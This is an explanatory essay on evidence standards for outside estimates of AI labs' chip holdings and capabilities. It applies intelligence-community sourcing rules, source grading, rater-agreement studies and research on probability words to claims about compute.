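# Standards of evidence for open-source assessments of AI labs and compute holdings

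## What outsiders can and cannot know about AI labs and their computing power

An open-source assessment is a judgment based only on material the public can obtain, such as company filings, building permits, satellite images, trade statistics and press reports. The phrase comes from intelligence work and is unrelated to open-source software. In AI, analysts mostly assess how much computing power a company or country has and what its models can do. They have to estimate computing power because AI companies rarely disclose which chips they have.

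Outsiders sometimes cannot find even a simple count. In *There's an awful lot we don't know about data centers*, Yglesias (2026) describes dropping a planned article after failing to find out how many data centers companies built in 2025 compared with earlier years. Yglesias adds that journalists dislike admitting to readers what they don't know, so they write around the gap.

### Chips, data centers and a common unit

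An AI chip is a processor that performs huge numbers of multiplications and additions at the same time, which is most of the work in running a neural network. Nvidia sells chips to many buyers, while Google and Amazon have their own designs, the TPU and Trainium. One chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026). A data center is a building or group of buildings that holds thousands of these chips in servers, along with the power supply, cooling and networking they need. "Compute" is the usual word for this hardware's capacity to train and run AI models.

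Labs spend compute on research experiments, on training new models, and on inference, which means running finished models for users. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, most of it for research and development. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, puts the share spent on serving customers at less than a third.

Since fleets mix many kinds of chip, analysts need a common unit. The usual one is the H100-equivalent, or H100e, after Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI (2026), a research institute that maintains public databases on AI hardware and models, calculates it like this:

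H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100)

"8-bit" refers to the precision of the numbers in the calculation. For chips that cannot work at that precision, Epoch AI uses the 16-bit figure. An H100 has a rated peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second. Google's TPUv7's peak is about 2.3 times as high, so one million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 has a peak of 1,299 trillion, so one million Trainium2s equal about 660,000 H100e. Two companies with a million chips each could therefore differ in computing power by a factor of about 3.5.

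H100e is good for adding up fleets but a poor guide to how many customers a fleet can serve, because it is based on chips' specification sheets and real performance varies with memory, networking and the job. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while their 8-bit compute had grown 2.6 times.

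### Six claims inside one question

An answer to "Who controls AI capabilities?" may be a claim about who owns the chips, who rents them, where they are, how much compute trained a given model, what that model can do, or who may use it. Each kind of claim needs its own evidence.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the chips they use. Epoch AI lists those chips under the cloud companies in its data on chip owners and under the labs in its separate data on chip users. Both entries are correct, but adding the two datasets together counts the same chips twice. With Google, a common mistake is to treat all the compute it owns as available to its lab, Google DeepMind, when cloud customers and products such as search take much of it.

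Saying that a lab "has" the computing power it rents also overstates how secure its access is. In May 2026 SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, filed to sell shares to the public. Willison (2026) reproduced the passage in which SpaceX described training its own model, Grok 5, at its Colossus II site while selling capacity there and at the older Colossus site to Anthropic. Under the deal, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. Bloomberg reported the total value as close to $45 billion in *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). But either side could end the deal with 90 days' notice, and the rent for 90 days is about $3.75 billion.

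When a cloud company runs a lab's model for the cloud company's own customers, the lab earns money from the chips used but may be unable to move them to research. Whether those chips count as the lab's compute depends on the definition, and in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) the choice changes a lab's total by around 10 to 25%.

Location is a separate question, and claims about countries tend to get it wrong. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, sorted the AI supply chain into 137 elements and asked which countries had a link to each. Companies headquartered in Switzerland had links to nine positions, while activity on Swiss soil accounted for one. Vietnamese companies had links to one position, while activity in Vietnam accounted for four. Liu and Turobov stress that neither kind of link is enough to establish government control. Epoch AI's "China"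 category of chip owners covers companies based in mainland China, not the Chinese state, and leaves out chips that those companies rent abroad. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, instead counted compute by where chips arrived, reporting that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

Any of these claims also needs a date and a stage of delivery, such as sold or in operation. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put worldwide sales at roughly 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running then if chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, or about 12 million if they take two.

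A chip fleet's capacity is measured in operations per second, while the compute used to train a model is measured in total operations. To convert between them, an analyst must know how many chips the lab assigned to the training run, for how long, and what fraction of their peak speed the run achieved.

Claims about what a model can do come from tests. Bogaart and colleagues describe an index that combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI used it to calculate a 72% probability that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was more capable than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, a comparison nobody could have made by counting chips. Who may use a model depends on how it is released. GLM 5.3 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download the numbers that make it work. In Epoch AI's offline tests, it built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, and people can use that ability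 without having their own data center.

An invented case shows how easily a true claim can become false. Suppose Alder, a Canadian cloud company, owns 200,000 H100e, half in Canada and half in Norway. Alder develops no models and rents the entire Norwegian half to Brume, a French lab. Brume trains its new model on 30,000 H100e for 60 days at 40% of peak speed and uses the rest of its chips for experiments and customers.

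A correct figure for computing power can become a false claim when a writer confuses owning chips with hosting them, developing AI, or using them in a training run. Alder owns 200,000 H100e. A newspaper reports that "Canada has 200,000 H100e", which is false as a statement about location because half of them are in Norway. A think tank then ranks Alder above Brume among AI developers, though Alder doesn't develop AI. Someone else, knowing that Brume rents 100,000 H100e, writes that it trained its model on all 100,000, which implies more than three times the roughly 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations the run actually took.

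### What each kind of source can know

The reliability of a claim depends on whether its author was in a position to know it. In *Analytic Standards* (2015), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, lists access, motivation, possible bias and age among the factors that affect a source's quality. The table assesses the access and motivation of the most common sources in work on AI.

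| Source | What its author is placed to know | What its author may want |
|---|---|---|
| Company statement | Its own chips, power and models | To impress investors, customers and recruits; it chooses which figures to publish |
| Securities filing | Spending, contracts, suppliers, business risks | To sell shares, with legal liability for false statements |
| Permit application | Planned buildings, generators, power and cooling | Approval, often with room to expand |
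| Satellite image | Buildings, cooling equipment, dates of construction; not the chips inside | The camera wants nothing, but the person who picks and labels the image may |
| Trade record | Declared value, type and route of goods | Smugglers have every reason to declare falsely |
| Indictment | Messages, bank records and testimony that prosecutors gathered | A conviction; the defense has yet to answer |
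| Paid analyst | Supply-chain contacts and private data | To sell subscriptions, which is a reason to keep methods private |
| Unnamed official | Possibly classified reports | Support for a policy; readers can check neither the access nor the motive |
| Leak | Internal documents or conversations | Whatever moved the leaker, on top of the original writer's own aims |

Even a source with perfect access can publish an ambiguous figure. OpenAI reported its total capacity in gigawatts without making clear whether it meant the power of the computing equipment or of the whole facility, including cooling. The difference matters because a data center typically draws about twice the rated power of its chips. Epoch AI judged it 90% likely that OpenAI meant the equipment, and its estimate accounts for the remaining uncertainty.

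Company filings reveal more about spending than about hardware. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) draws on Anthropic's prospectus to list its suppliers, give the size of its commitments and report that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are at once its suppliers, competitors, investors and customers. An outsider would struggle to establish those terms any other way. But $567 billion is the upper end of what Anthropic has promised to spend, under contracts that in some cases run for up to 20 years, and should not be read as a measure of the chips it already has.

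The first thing to ask about a leak is who wrote the original and for whom. One of the main estimates of Anthropic's power capacity at the end of 2025 comes from a leaked memo OpenAI wrote for its own investors. OpenAI presumably follows the market closely, but it also had a reason to look bigger than Anthropic. Epoch AI used the figure, called it "potentially-biased", and allowed for a larger error than in OpenAI's statement about itself. That seems right, since discarding the memo would have wasted evidence.

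Trade records are most useful in pairs, since two governments record the same shipment. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. "Consistent with" is the right wording because customs figures also differ for innocent reasons, such as different rules on where goods came from. Investigators can learn more by combining sources that have different gaps. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, combined Chinese government records with Southeast Asian trade data and corporate data to trace the routes by which restricted Nvidia chips "likely" reach Chinese users.

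### Likelihood, confidence and intervals

That "likely" expresses likelihood, which is how probable it is that a claim is true. Analytic confidence is how sound the analyst thinks the basis for the judgment is. People mix the two up in everyday speech. Saylor Academy's *Looking at the Fine Print* gives the example of a fan who is "highly confident" that New England will win the Super Bowl, but means only that a win is very likely.

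Suppose two analysts each estimate a 70% chance that Brume is the tenant of a certain data center. One has read the lease, which names Brume but allows it to pass the space to a partner. The other has heard a rumor. The first analyst should be much more confident in the estimate, because one more phone call could move the second to 20% or 95%, while the first would probably stay near 70%. ODNI tells its analysts not to state a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, and it publishes a scale of probability words for likelihood. The National Intelligence University traces years of inconsistent use of confidence levels to ODNI's 2007 directive, which required them but did not define them.

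When estimating quantities, analysts often give a 90% interval, a range they expect to contain the true value nine times in ten. Epoch AI produces its intervals by simulation. A program picks a plausible value for each uncertain input, such as the watts each chip needs or the price of renting it, and computes the answer. It repeats this thousands of times and sorts the results. With 10,000 runs, the 500th and 9,500th results mark the ends of the interval, and the middle one is the headline estimate. Epoch AI admits to "some guesswork" in choosing the inputs, and the interval can reflect only the uncertainties it thought to include. If a lab has a large fleet of chips that nobody outside knows about, the true figure may lie well beyond the range.

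Two companies' estimated ranges can overlap even when it is clear which company has more chips. Suppose the world's stock of some chip is between 8 and 12 million, and company A holds 30% of it and company B 25%. A then has 2.4 to 3.6 million and B has 2.0 to 3.0 million. The ranges overlap, but A has more whatever the total is. Epoch AI warns its readers about this. It also warns that when it gives a figure without an interval, it has no probability model for that figure, and the missing interval doesn't mean the figure is certain.

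An analyst is well calibrated if about 70% of the claims they rate at 70% turn out to be true, and about 90% of their 90% intervals contain the true value. Judging calibration requires a series of estimates and, later, the true answers, which AI companies seldom supply.

### Who publishes these claims and who relies on them

People who publish compute estimates also read one another's work, which creates a risk of circular reporting, where several reports seem to confirm each other but rest on a single origin. In January 2026 Epoch AI released a database of chip sales that put global capacity above 15 million H100e. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) repeated the number, credited Epoch AI, and noted that the number was based on financial reports and analysts' estimates. A later writer who cites the database, the news story and one of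 those analysts may be citing the same evidence three times.

The chain of citations often ends in government. Epoch AI lists the Stanford AI Index, the UK government and major policy institutions among those that cite it, so a figure in an official document may come from the same public database that a reader is using the document to check. Estimates of chip smuggling reach policy debates in a similar way. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), a discussion of chip tracking at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, opened with what "one estimate" implied about smuggling into China, while US policymakers were weighing rules to verify where chips are.

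Paid analysts sell most of their work to companies and investors. Epoch AI relies heavily on what they make public and tells readers that its own data is no substitute for the paid work. Investors use compute figures for purposes that Epoch AI warns against. Before Anthropic published its accounts, PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, used compute data to infer that the company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, was about 44%. It wrote that this "confirms the margin half" of the case for a $965 billion valuation. "Confirms" is a strong word for such an inference, and PitchBook itself estimates that a margin below 35% would cut the company's fair value by 70 to 81%.

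## What written standards require of sources and judgments

US intelligence agencies have binding rules on how analysts source a claim and how strongly they word it. The rules don't apply to PitchBook, Epoch AI or anyone else outside government, but most of them are public, and outside writers can copy the useful parts.

The U.S. intelligence community's analytic standards came out of two failures. Its agencies didn't foresee the attacks of September 11, 2001, and in October 2002 they wrongly judged that Iraq had active programs for weapons of mass destruction. Congress responded in 2004 with a law that called for standards of "proper analytic tradecraft". The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), created in the same reforms, published them in 2007 as Intelligence Community Directive 203 and issued the current version in January 2015.

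Some scholars think this fixed the wrong problem, because policymakers had failed more badly than analysts. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman review the dispute in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* and recount an episode that supports the critics. Much of the case that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories rested on a source code-named Curve Ball. The only US intelligence official who had met him raised doubts with the CIA. A CIA manager replied that the war would happen whatever Curve Ball had said, though "we owe somebody a sentence or two of warning". A rule about describing sources can't do much when managers believe their superiors don't want to hear about a source's problems.

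### Nine standards for analysis

Directive 203 requires analysts to be objective, timely and independent of politics, and to use all available information. It also lists nine narrower "tradecraft" standards.

| Standard | What the analyst has to do |
|---|---|
| 1. Sources | Explain how good the sources, data and methods are |
| 2. Uncertainty | State how likely a judgment is, how sound its basis is, and where the doubt comes from |
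| 3. Information and judgment | Keep evidence, assumptions and conclusions apart, and explain what follows if a crucial assumption is wrong |
| 4. Alternatives | Assess other plausible explanations, above all when the uncertainty is large or a surprise would be costly |
| 5. Relevance | Address what the reader has to decide |
| 6. Argument | Put the main message first and acknowledge important contrary evidence |
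| 7. Change | Tell readers whether the judgment differs from earlier published ones, and why |
| 8. Accuracy | Make judgments precise enough for someone to check later, and don't dodge the hard ones |
| 9. Visuals | Use a chart, map or table where it is clearer than text |

Epoch AI followed the third standard when it gave two figures for the world's working AI chips, each based on a different assumption about delivery time. Readers can see the assumption and how much it affects the figure. The second standard comes with a fixed scale of probability words, on which "likely" means 55 to 80%.

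The nine standards have not changed since 2015, though ODNI has made two technical amendments. One makes its ombuds, the official who hears analysts' complaints about bias and political pressure, head of a network of ombuds across the agencies. The published text dates this amendment to January 21, 2022, which can't be right, because the amendment cites a memo signed that August. The other amendment requires analysts to take training in the standards every year. It probably follows from a law of December 23, 2022, on annual training in analytic standards, which CustomsMobile reproduces in its statutory notes.

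### Showing where a claim comes from

A companion rule, Directive 206, covers citations. ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* gives analysts four ways to present their sources.

A source reference citation is a numbered endnote. Analysts must add an endnote whenever they name a source or rely on one for any part of the analysis. The note gives the author or producer, title, date and page, plus anything else a reader needs to find the document. It should point to the most original usable source. An analyst using the figure of 15 million H100e should therefore cite Epoch AI's database rather than The Decoder's story about it.

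An appended reference citation is optional and lists background reading that no judgment depends on. Each one needs a short explanation of why it is included, and analysts may not add them just to show how much they have read.

A source descriptor is a short note on a single source's access, motive and other qualities. If the main text names the source, the descriptor should appear right beside the name.

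A source summary statement assesses all the sources together, identifying which matter most to the main judgments and which truly support or contradict each other. ODNI "strongly" encourages these statements but doesn't require them, which is odd because they are the directive's best protection against circular reporting. Endnotes alone can make that problem worse, since three notes that trace back to one source look like three confirmations.

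The public seldom sees any of this because Directive 206 orders agencies to remove the sourcing from a product before they release it. A declassified assessment is therefore a poor model for a public writer. In December 2024 ODNI signed a supplement that, according to Federal News Network, standardizes how agencies cite open-source and commercial data, including AI services.

Directive 206 requires agencies to keep a record of any online source that may change. They must keep it for at least one year or, if the product has a stated period of validity, for at least that period or five years, whichever is shorter. A year is too short for most claims about AI companies, because the figures that could confirm or refute them may come out much later.

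The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020) has more demanding rules. The United Nations human rights office and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote it for people who investigate atrocities and may have to defend their evidence in court. An investigator who finds a relevant page should save its address, its source code, a full image of it and any photos or videos on it, and should record who collected them and when. The investigator then computes a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file. Changing even one pixel of a saved photo changes the hash, so a matching hash years later shows that nobody has altered the copy, though not that the photo was genuine to begin with.

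Checking that is a separate job, which the protocol divides into source, technical and content analysis. Suppose an anonymous account posts a photo of server racks and says they are at site Y. For source analysis, investigators ask who runs the account and how they could have got inside. For technical analysis, they examine the file for its creation date, location data and signs of editing. For content analysis, they compare what is visible, such as the ceiling, the cabling or the view through a door, with other images of the site. These rules make good sense, but they are the working customs of lawyers and investigators and didn't come from experiments on which checks catch the most fakes.

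### Grading sources with letters and numbers

NATO uses a shorter system, which gives each report a letter for the source and a number for the information. It is also known as the Admiralty Code because British naval intelligence devised it during the Second World War.

| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
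| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

Graders should choose the letter and the number separately, because a source with an excellent record can pass on something implausible (A5) and a known liar can say something that others have confirmed (E1). F and 6 mean that the grader has no basis for a judgment, as with a new source or a claim about a subject nobody has reported on before, so they are not the lowest grades on their scales.

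In practice people don't rate the source and the information separately. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) review research going back to a 1968 study in which graders mostly gave matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3. Later work suggested that graders let the source's letter guide the number. If so, the number often adds little to what the reader already knows from the letter.

The people who receive the grades also have trouble interpreting them. In a 1975 study by Samet, US Army captains read reports with different grades and chose which of two camps was more likely to be attacked. They later assigned a probability to each grade. A captain who thought an A3 report pointed to a likelier attack than a C1 report should also have given A3 the higher probability. In a third of cases, the probabilities contradicted the earlier choice or were equal for the two grades, and the vast majority of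 captains were inconsistent at least some of the time.

In a 2023 study, analysts judged the same graded information twice. Their judgments changed more when the letter and number did not match, as in A5 or E1. A two-part grade ought to be most useful in those cases, since a single grade could replace a matching pair. But the samples were small, and Kelly and colleagues warn that the way the study measured consistency may have produced some of the effect. For their own experiments, they recruited 74 Canadian and British analysts, only 62% of whom said they were familiar with the two scales.

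The code is a bad fit for public writing even when people use it properly. The letter depends on the source's record, so a writer who quotes a construction manager or a county clerk for the first time should put F. "A manager who left the project in 2024" is slightly longer but gives the reader far more information. The definition of 1 is still worth keeping because it requires confirmation from another source, and a second article that repeats the first one's number doesn't count.

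### Whether raters agree

A standard isn't much of a guide if two competent people apply it to the same report and reach different verdicts. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman knew of no earlier test of whether people applying Directive 203 agree. They argue that its defenders assume that different people can apply the standards consistently, that the standards capture good reasoning, and that good reasoning leads to accurate judgments. Their two experiments tested the first two of these assumptions.

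The researchers took 27 reports that members of a research project had written about reasoning puzzles. Each puzzle came with all the information needed to solve it. In the first experiment, 41 postgraduate students rated the reports as poor, fair, good or excellent on most of the standards, using a simplified version of ODNI's rating scale. The students had about half an hour to study the scale and no training. Three students rated each report.

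Marcoci and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which compares how much scores differ between reports with how much they differ between people rating the same report. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and a value near 0 means that a report's score depends mostly on who rated it. The untrained students reached 0.29 when all the standards counted equally, and 0 under a second scoring method that gave more weight to evidence and reasoning. This low agreement counts against critics' claim that the standards are just common sense, because people usually agree about common sense.

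The second experiment used 36 new students, who first spent 45 minutes in groups of two or three agreeing on how to score a practice report. Agreement rose to 0.61 with equal weights. The correlation between the students' scores and those of experts on the puzzles also rose, from 0.29 to 0.61.

The evidence for this large apparent improvement is thin. The 0.61 comes from only ten reports, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.10 to 0.89, which overlaps most of the interval for the untrained students. The second experiment also used the 13 reports on which agreement had been lowest in the first. Some of that disagreement was presumably chance and would have shrunk with new raters even without training. Students who had practiced together also went on to rate the same report, so they may have picked up one another's habits rather than a shared reading of the standards. The gap between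 two people scoring the same report fell from 5.4 points to 4.1 on a 24-point scale.

Training brought the students closer to agreement on uncertainty, alternatives, implications and visuals, but they still disagreed substantially about how well a report described its sources, whether its judgments were accurate and whether its argument was clear. The disagreement about sources is the most discouraging result for open-source work, because readers mostly need the writer to describe the sources. Single raters also remained unreliable after training, and Marcoci and colleagues conclude that nobody should assess a report alone.

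Tim van Gelder, who belongs to the same research project, describes a later study in which raters again agreed poorly as individuals but reasonably well once the researchers combined three independent ratings. ODNI's official procedure also uses three people, two who agree on a score and a third who checks it. Neither study used ODNI's staff or real intelligence reports, so outsiders don't know how well the official procedure works.

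Van Gelder also objects to the rating scale, a 26-page document that ODNI doesn't appear to have published. Raters in the later study complained that it encouraged box-ticking. A tired rater can give a report credit for having a paragraph labeled "assumptions" without doing the harder work of noticing an assumption the report left out. Some standards combine separate things. The first standard allows one score for describing sources and methods, though a writer may describe sources carefully and never mention methods. Other standards overlap, since good argument usually includes weighing alternatives.

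Adding up the scores is also a problem because a report with hopeless logic can still earn 21 points out of 24 if eight standards are worth three points each. Van Gelder prefers a minimum level for essentials such as logic. Raters could judge overall quality with less work by deducting points for specific faults instead of verifying every virtue. The eighth standard, accuracy, has no points. Its levels are "unclear", "conditioned" and "unconditioned", which appear from their names to describe how firmly a report states its conclusion, not whether the conclusion came true.

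Mandel, Hendriks and Irwin (2022) surveyed 108 intelligence professionals for *Policy for promoting analytic rigor in intelligence*. The respondents strongly endorsed every part of Directive 203, the aims more than the means, and believed that their organizations complied well. But people who agree that a report should describe its sources properly can still disagree about whether a particular report does.

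The third assumption, that following the standards makes judgments more accurate, matters most and has the least support. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers called the agencies' reliance on it a "massive institutional bet". Richard Immerman, a historian of the reforms, has written that a few studies link good tradecraft to accuracy, but Marcoci and colleagues had no access to them. For now, most of what Directives 203 and 206 require is professional custom. The better argument for these requirements is that they show readers what a claim is based on, which is useful whether or not they make the writer more accurate.

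### Rewriting one claim

A hypothetical newsletter or social media post claims that "Company X runs 100,000 H100s at site Y." The writer's two sources are an executive at Company X, who gave the number in an interview, and a county permit that allows the site to draw 150 megawatts.

The permit shows that the executive's number is possible, but not which chips are in the building or whether they are switched on. An H100 has a rated power of 700 watts, and a data center draws about twice the rated power of its chips, so 100,000 H100s need about 140 megawatts. The same permit would also fit 75,000 newer chips rated at 1,000 watts each, or a half-empty building.

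A version that follows the two directives might read like this:

> Company X likely had about 100,000 H100s at site Y in March 2026. The number comes from the company's vice president for infrastructure, who oversees the site but had a motive to exaggerate because X was raising money (interview with the *Y County Courier*, March 3, 2026; copy saved March 4, 2026). This estimate assumes that "have" meant installed and not ordered. No public source shows how many were running. A county permit, which is independent of the vice president, allows enough power for that many chips but does not mention chips (Y County Building Department, electrical permit 25-0417, June 9, 2025, page 3). The landlord applied for the permit and had reason to ask for more power than the first tenant would need. Delivery records would make the estimate more likely, and a recent satellite image of unfinished cooling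 equipment would make it less likely. For further reading, the county's planning file for site Y describes later phases of construction.

The rewrite's drawback is that it is several times as long as the original. Most readers will stop after the first paragraph, so the executive's motive and the limits of the permit belong there, not in the notes. The rewrite changes "runs" to "had" because neither source showed that the chips were working. It also dates the claim, so a later disclosure can prove it right or wrong. The executive's statement might get F3 on the NATO scale, which would be correct but would leave out the fundraising.

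"Likely" is still the writer's own judgment. The two directives require the writer to show the basis for it, but a second analyst with the same interview and permit could reasonably choose "roughly even odds".

### Which rules suit public writers

Most of the rules in that example require no secret material or staff. Any writer can cite the original document, keep a dated copy of it, describe each source's access and motive, separate evidence from assumption, and tell readers when an estimate has changed. A public writer can follow some of these rules better than an intelligence agency can, because a link lets readers open the permit and check it themselves.

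Other rules make sense only for classified work. Endnotes under Directive 206 carry secrecy markings, and analysts have to take their descriptions of secret sources from the original intelligence reports. Public writers have to write their own source descriptions, as the directive also lets analysts do for public material. Unnamed officials are the difficult case. Naming them would break a promise, but readers learn almost nothing about a source from "a person familiar with the matter". A description such as "an official who has read the report and supports tighter export rules" lets readers allow for the source's motive, and it protects the source's identity as long as it fits more than one person.

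The directives also depend on institutional support for the analyst. Agencies must review their products against the standards, and analysts can take complaints to an ombuds. A newsletter writer may have no editor. Because single raters did so poorly, it seems sensible to have two people separately check a draft for specific faults. However, the experiments tested how people score finished reports, not whether such checks improve a draft.

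Intelligence analysts also know who will read their work and what decision it will inform. Directive 203 bars them from avoiding a difficult judgment just to reduce the risk of being wrong. Yglesias had no such duty and could drop an article when he lacked the numbers, which is often the right choice for a public writer. Public writers also can't know who will repeat their figures, and people will copy a number without the paragraph around it. They should put the most important qualification in the same sentence as the number, so that anyone who quotes the sentence includes both.

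## Experiments on probability words and confidence labels

In a US intelligence report, "likely" has an official meaning. Directive 203 divides probability into seven bands and gives analysts two terms for each.

| Probability | First set of terms | Second set of terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
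| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

ODNI strongly encourages analysts to use only one set of terms, and a report that mixes sets must include a note saying that the paired terms mean the same thing. Neighboring bands share a boundary, so an analyst can call an 80% chance either "likely" or "very likely". No term covers a chance below 1% or above 99%.

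Other institutions define the same words differently. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, used "likely" in its 2007 report for anything above 66% and "very likely" for anything above 90%. Intelligence analysts would therefore call an 85% chance "very likely", while under the IPCC's definitions it is "likely".

### How readers interpret the words

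In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested whether readers understood the IPCC's probability terms. In the study, 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community read 13 sentences based on the 2007 report. For each one, they gave the probability they thought the IPCC meant, plus the lowest and highest values that would fit. One group saw no definitions, and another could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. Two more groups saw a range of percentages printed beside each term.

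The volunteers' interpretations fell outside the IPCC's definitions 53% of the time when the sentences had no percentages, and 41% of the time when they did. Most errors were toward the middle of the scale. A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%.

The errors were worst for "very unlikely", which the IPCC defines as below 10%. The median reading was 33% without percentages and 17% with them. The wording of the test may have exaggerated these errors. The researchers had rewritten some of the IPCC's positive sentences to get enough negative ones, and one result said it was "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent", which anyone who misses the "not" will answer with a high number.

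A later version of the experiment included about 10,000 people in 24 countries. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, a news item on the study, 27% interpreted the terms as the IPCC intended, and 40% did when they also saw the numbers.

The IPCC's scale is also confusing in itself, because anything "very likely" is also "likely". *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar experiment with Directive 203's bands, which don't overlap this way. The 924 volunteers, about half of them Australian, each read eight sentences from US intelligence reports in one of four formats.

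| What readers saw | Best estimates inside the official band | Average overlap between the reader's range and the band |
|---|---|---|
| The term alone | 59% | 32% |
| The term and a link to the table of bands | 64% | 39% |
| The term and a pop-up showing its band | 65% | 40% |
| The term with its band in brackets | 82% | 66% |

Wintle and colleagues' overlap scores understate agreement with the official ranges because they divide the overlap by the full span of both ranges. A reader who took "likely" to mean 60–70%, entirely inside the official 55–80%, scored only 40%. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, called this measure "unduly punitive" and reanalyzed the data, but still found that official scales do a poor job of getting writers and readers to agree on what the words mean.

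The link did little because people rarely used it. Fewer than half of the volunteers who were given the link ever clicked it, and those who did clicked it for an average of two sentences out of eight. These were study volunteers who had been told to use it, so ordinary newsletter readers would probably click even less. Publishers who define "likely" on a methods page should assume that most of their readers have never seen the definition.

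Readers' interpretations fit the official bands better for some probability words than for others. *"Very Likely" Means "Uncertain"?* (2026) pools earlier studies and puts the average reading of "very likely" at 85%, well inside Directive 203's band. A review of health research, *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, found an average of 84%. The pooled average for "unlikely" is 20%, at the bottom of the official 20–45% band, so an analyst who writes "unlikely" for a 40% chance will mislead the average reader. In Wintle and colleagues' experiment, readers also disagreed with one another more about "unlikely" and "very unlikely" than about the positive terms.

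One possible solution is to change the bands to fit what people already think the words mean. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built such scales from people's readings. This helps in the middle of the range but creates a problem at the ends, where readers interpret even the strongest words mildly. Wintle and colleagues' volunteers gave "almost no chance" a higher probability than the directive does, so it would be hard to express a 1% risk on a scale based on their readings.

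Many claims use words that do not appear on any probability scale. An early CIA survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers found reasonable agreement on "likely" and "probable" but none on "possible", "might" or "we believe". The policy officers consistently read lower probabilities into the expressions than the analysts did. Readers can infer almost nothing about probability from a headline that a company "might" have 100,000 chips.

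### What numbers add

Even if every reader knew the official bands, replacing a number with a word would still lose some of what the writer knows. Suppose an analyst gives each of 100 claims a 57% chance of being true and each of another 100 a 78% chance, and exactly 57 and 78 of them turn out true. All 200 claims fall in the "likely" band. The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting true as 1 and false as 0, so lower scores are better. The analyst's own numbers score 0.208. Replacing them all with 67.5%, the middle of the "likely" band, raises the score to 0.219, about 5% worse.

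In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman and colleagues (2018) rounded 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament to match common sets of probability words, including the ones US analysts use. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy. Wintle and colleagues cite evidence that forecasters can reliably distinguish nine to twelve levels of probability, more than the directive's seven. These findings justify choosing between 60% and 75%, but not writing "73.4%".

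Numbers also let other people check how good an analyst's judgment is. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence*, compared 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit with what later happened. Barnes had spent years persuading the unit's analysts to put numbers beside their probability words, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". The forecasts were well calibrated. When they erred, they were mostly too cautious, so events the analysts thought probable happened somewhat more often than their numbers implied.

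Friedman tested about 2,000 national security officials for *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) and found that they were overconfident, like the general public. Two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. The Canadian analysts may have done better because they were writing finished reports on subjects they followed for a living. A blogger who works alone to estimate a lab's chip count and seldom learns the answer is probably more like Friedman's officials than the Canadian analysts.

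The usual objection to numbers is that they make a guess look like a measurement. Barnes's analysts raised it too, and they disliked percentages most, which is partly why the unit wrote "1/10". According to Wintle and colleagues, the analysts got used to the numbers, and using them made the analysts pay more attention to their judgments. A CIA history describes an earlier experiment in the United States. The Defense Intelligence Agency began printing percentages in two of its main product lines in January 1976, but later dropped the experiment.

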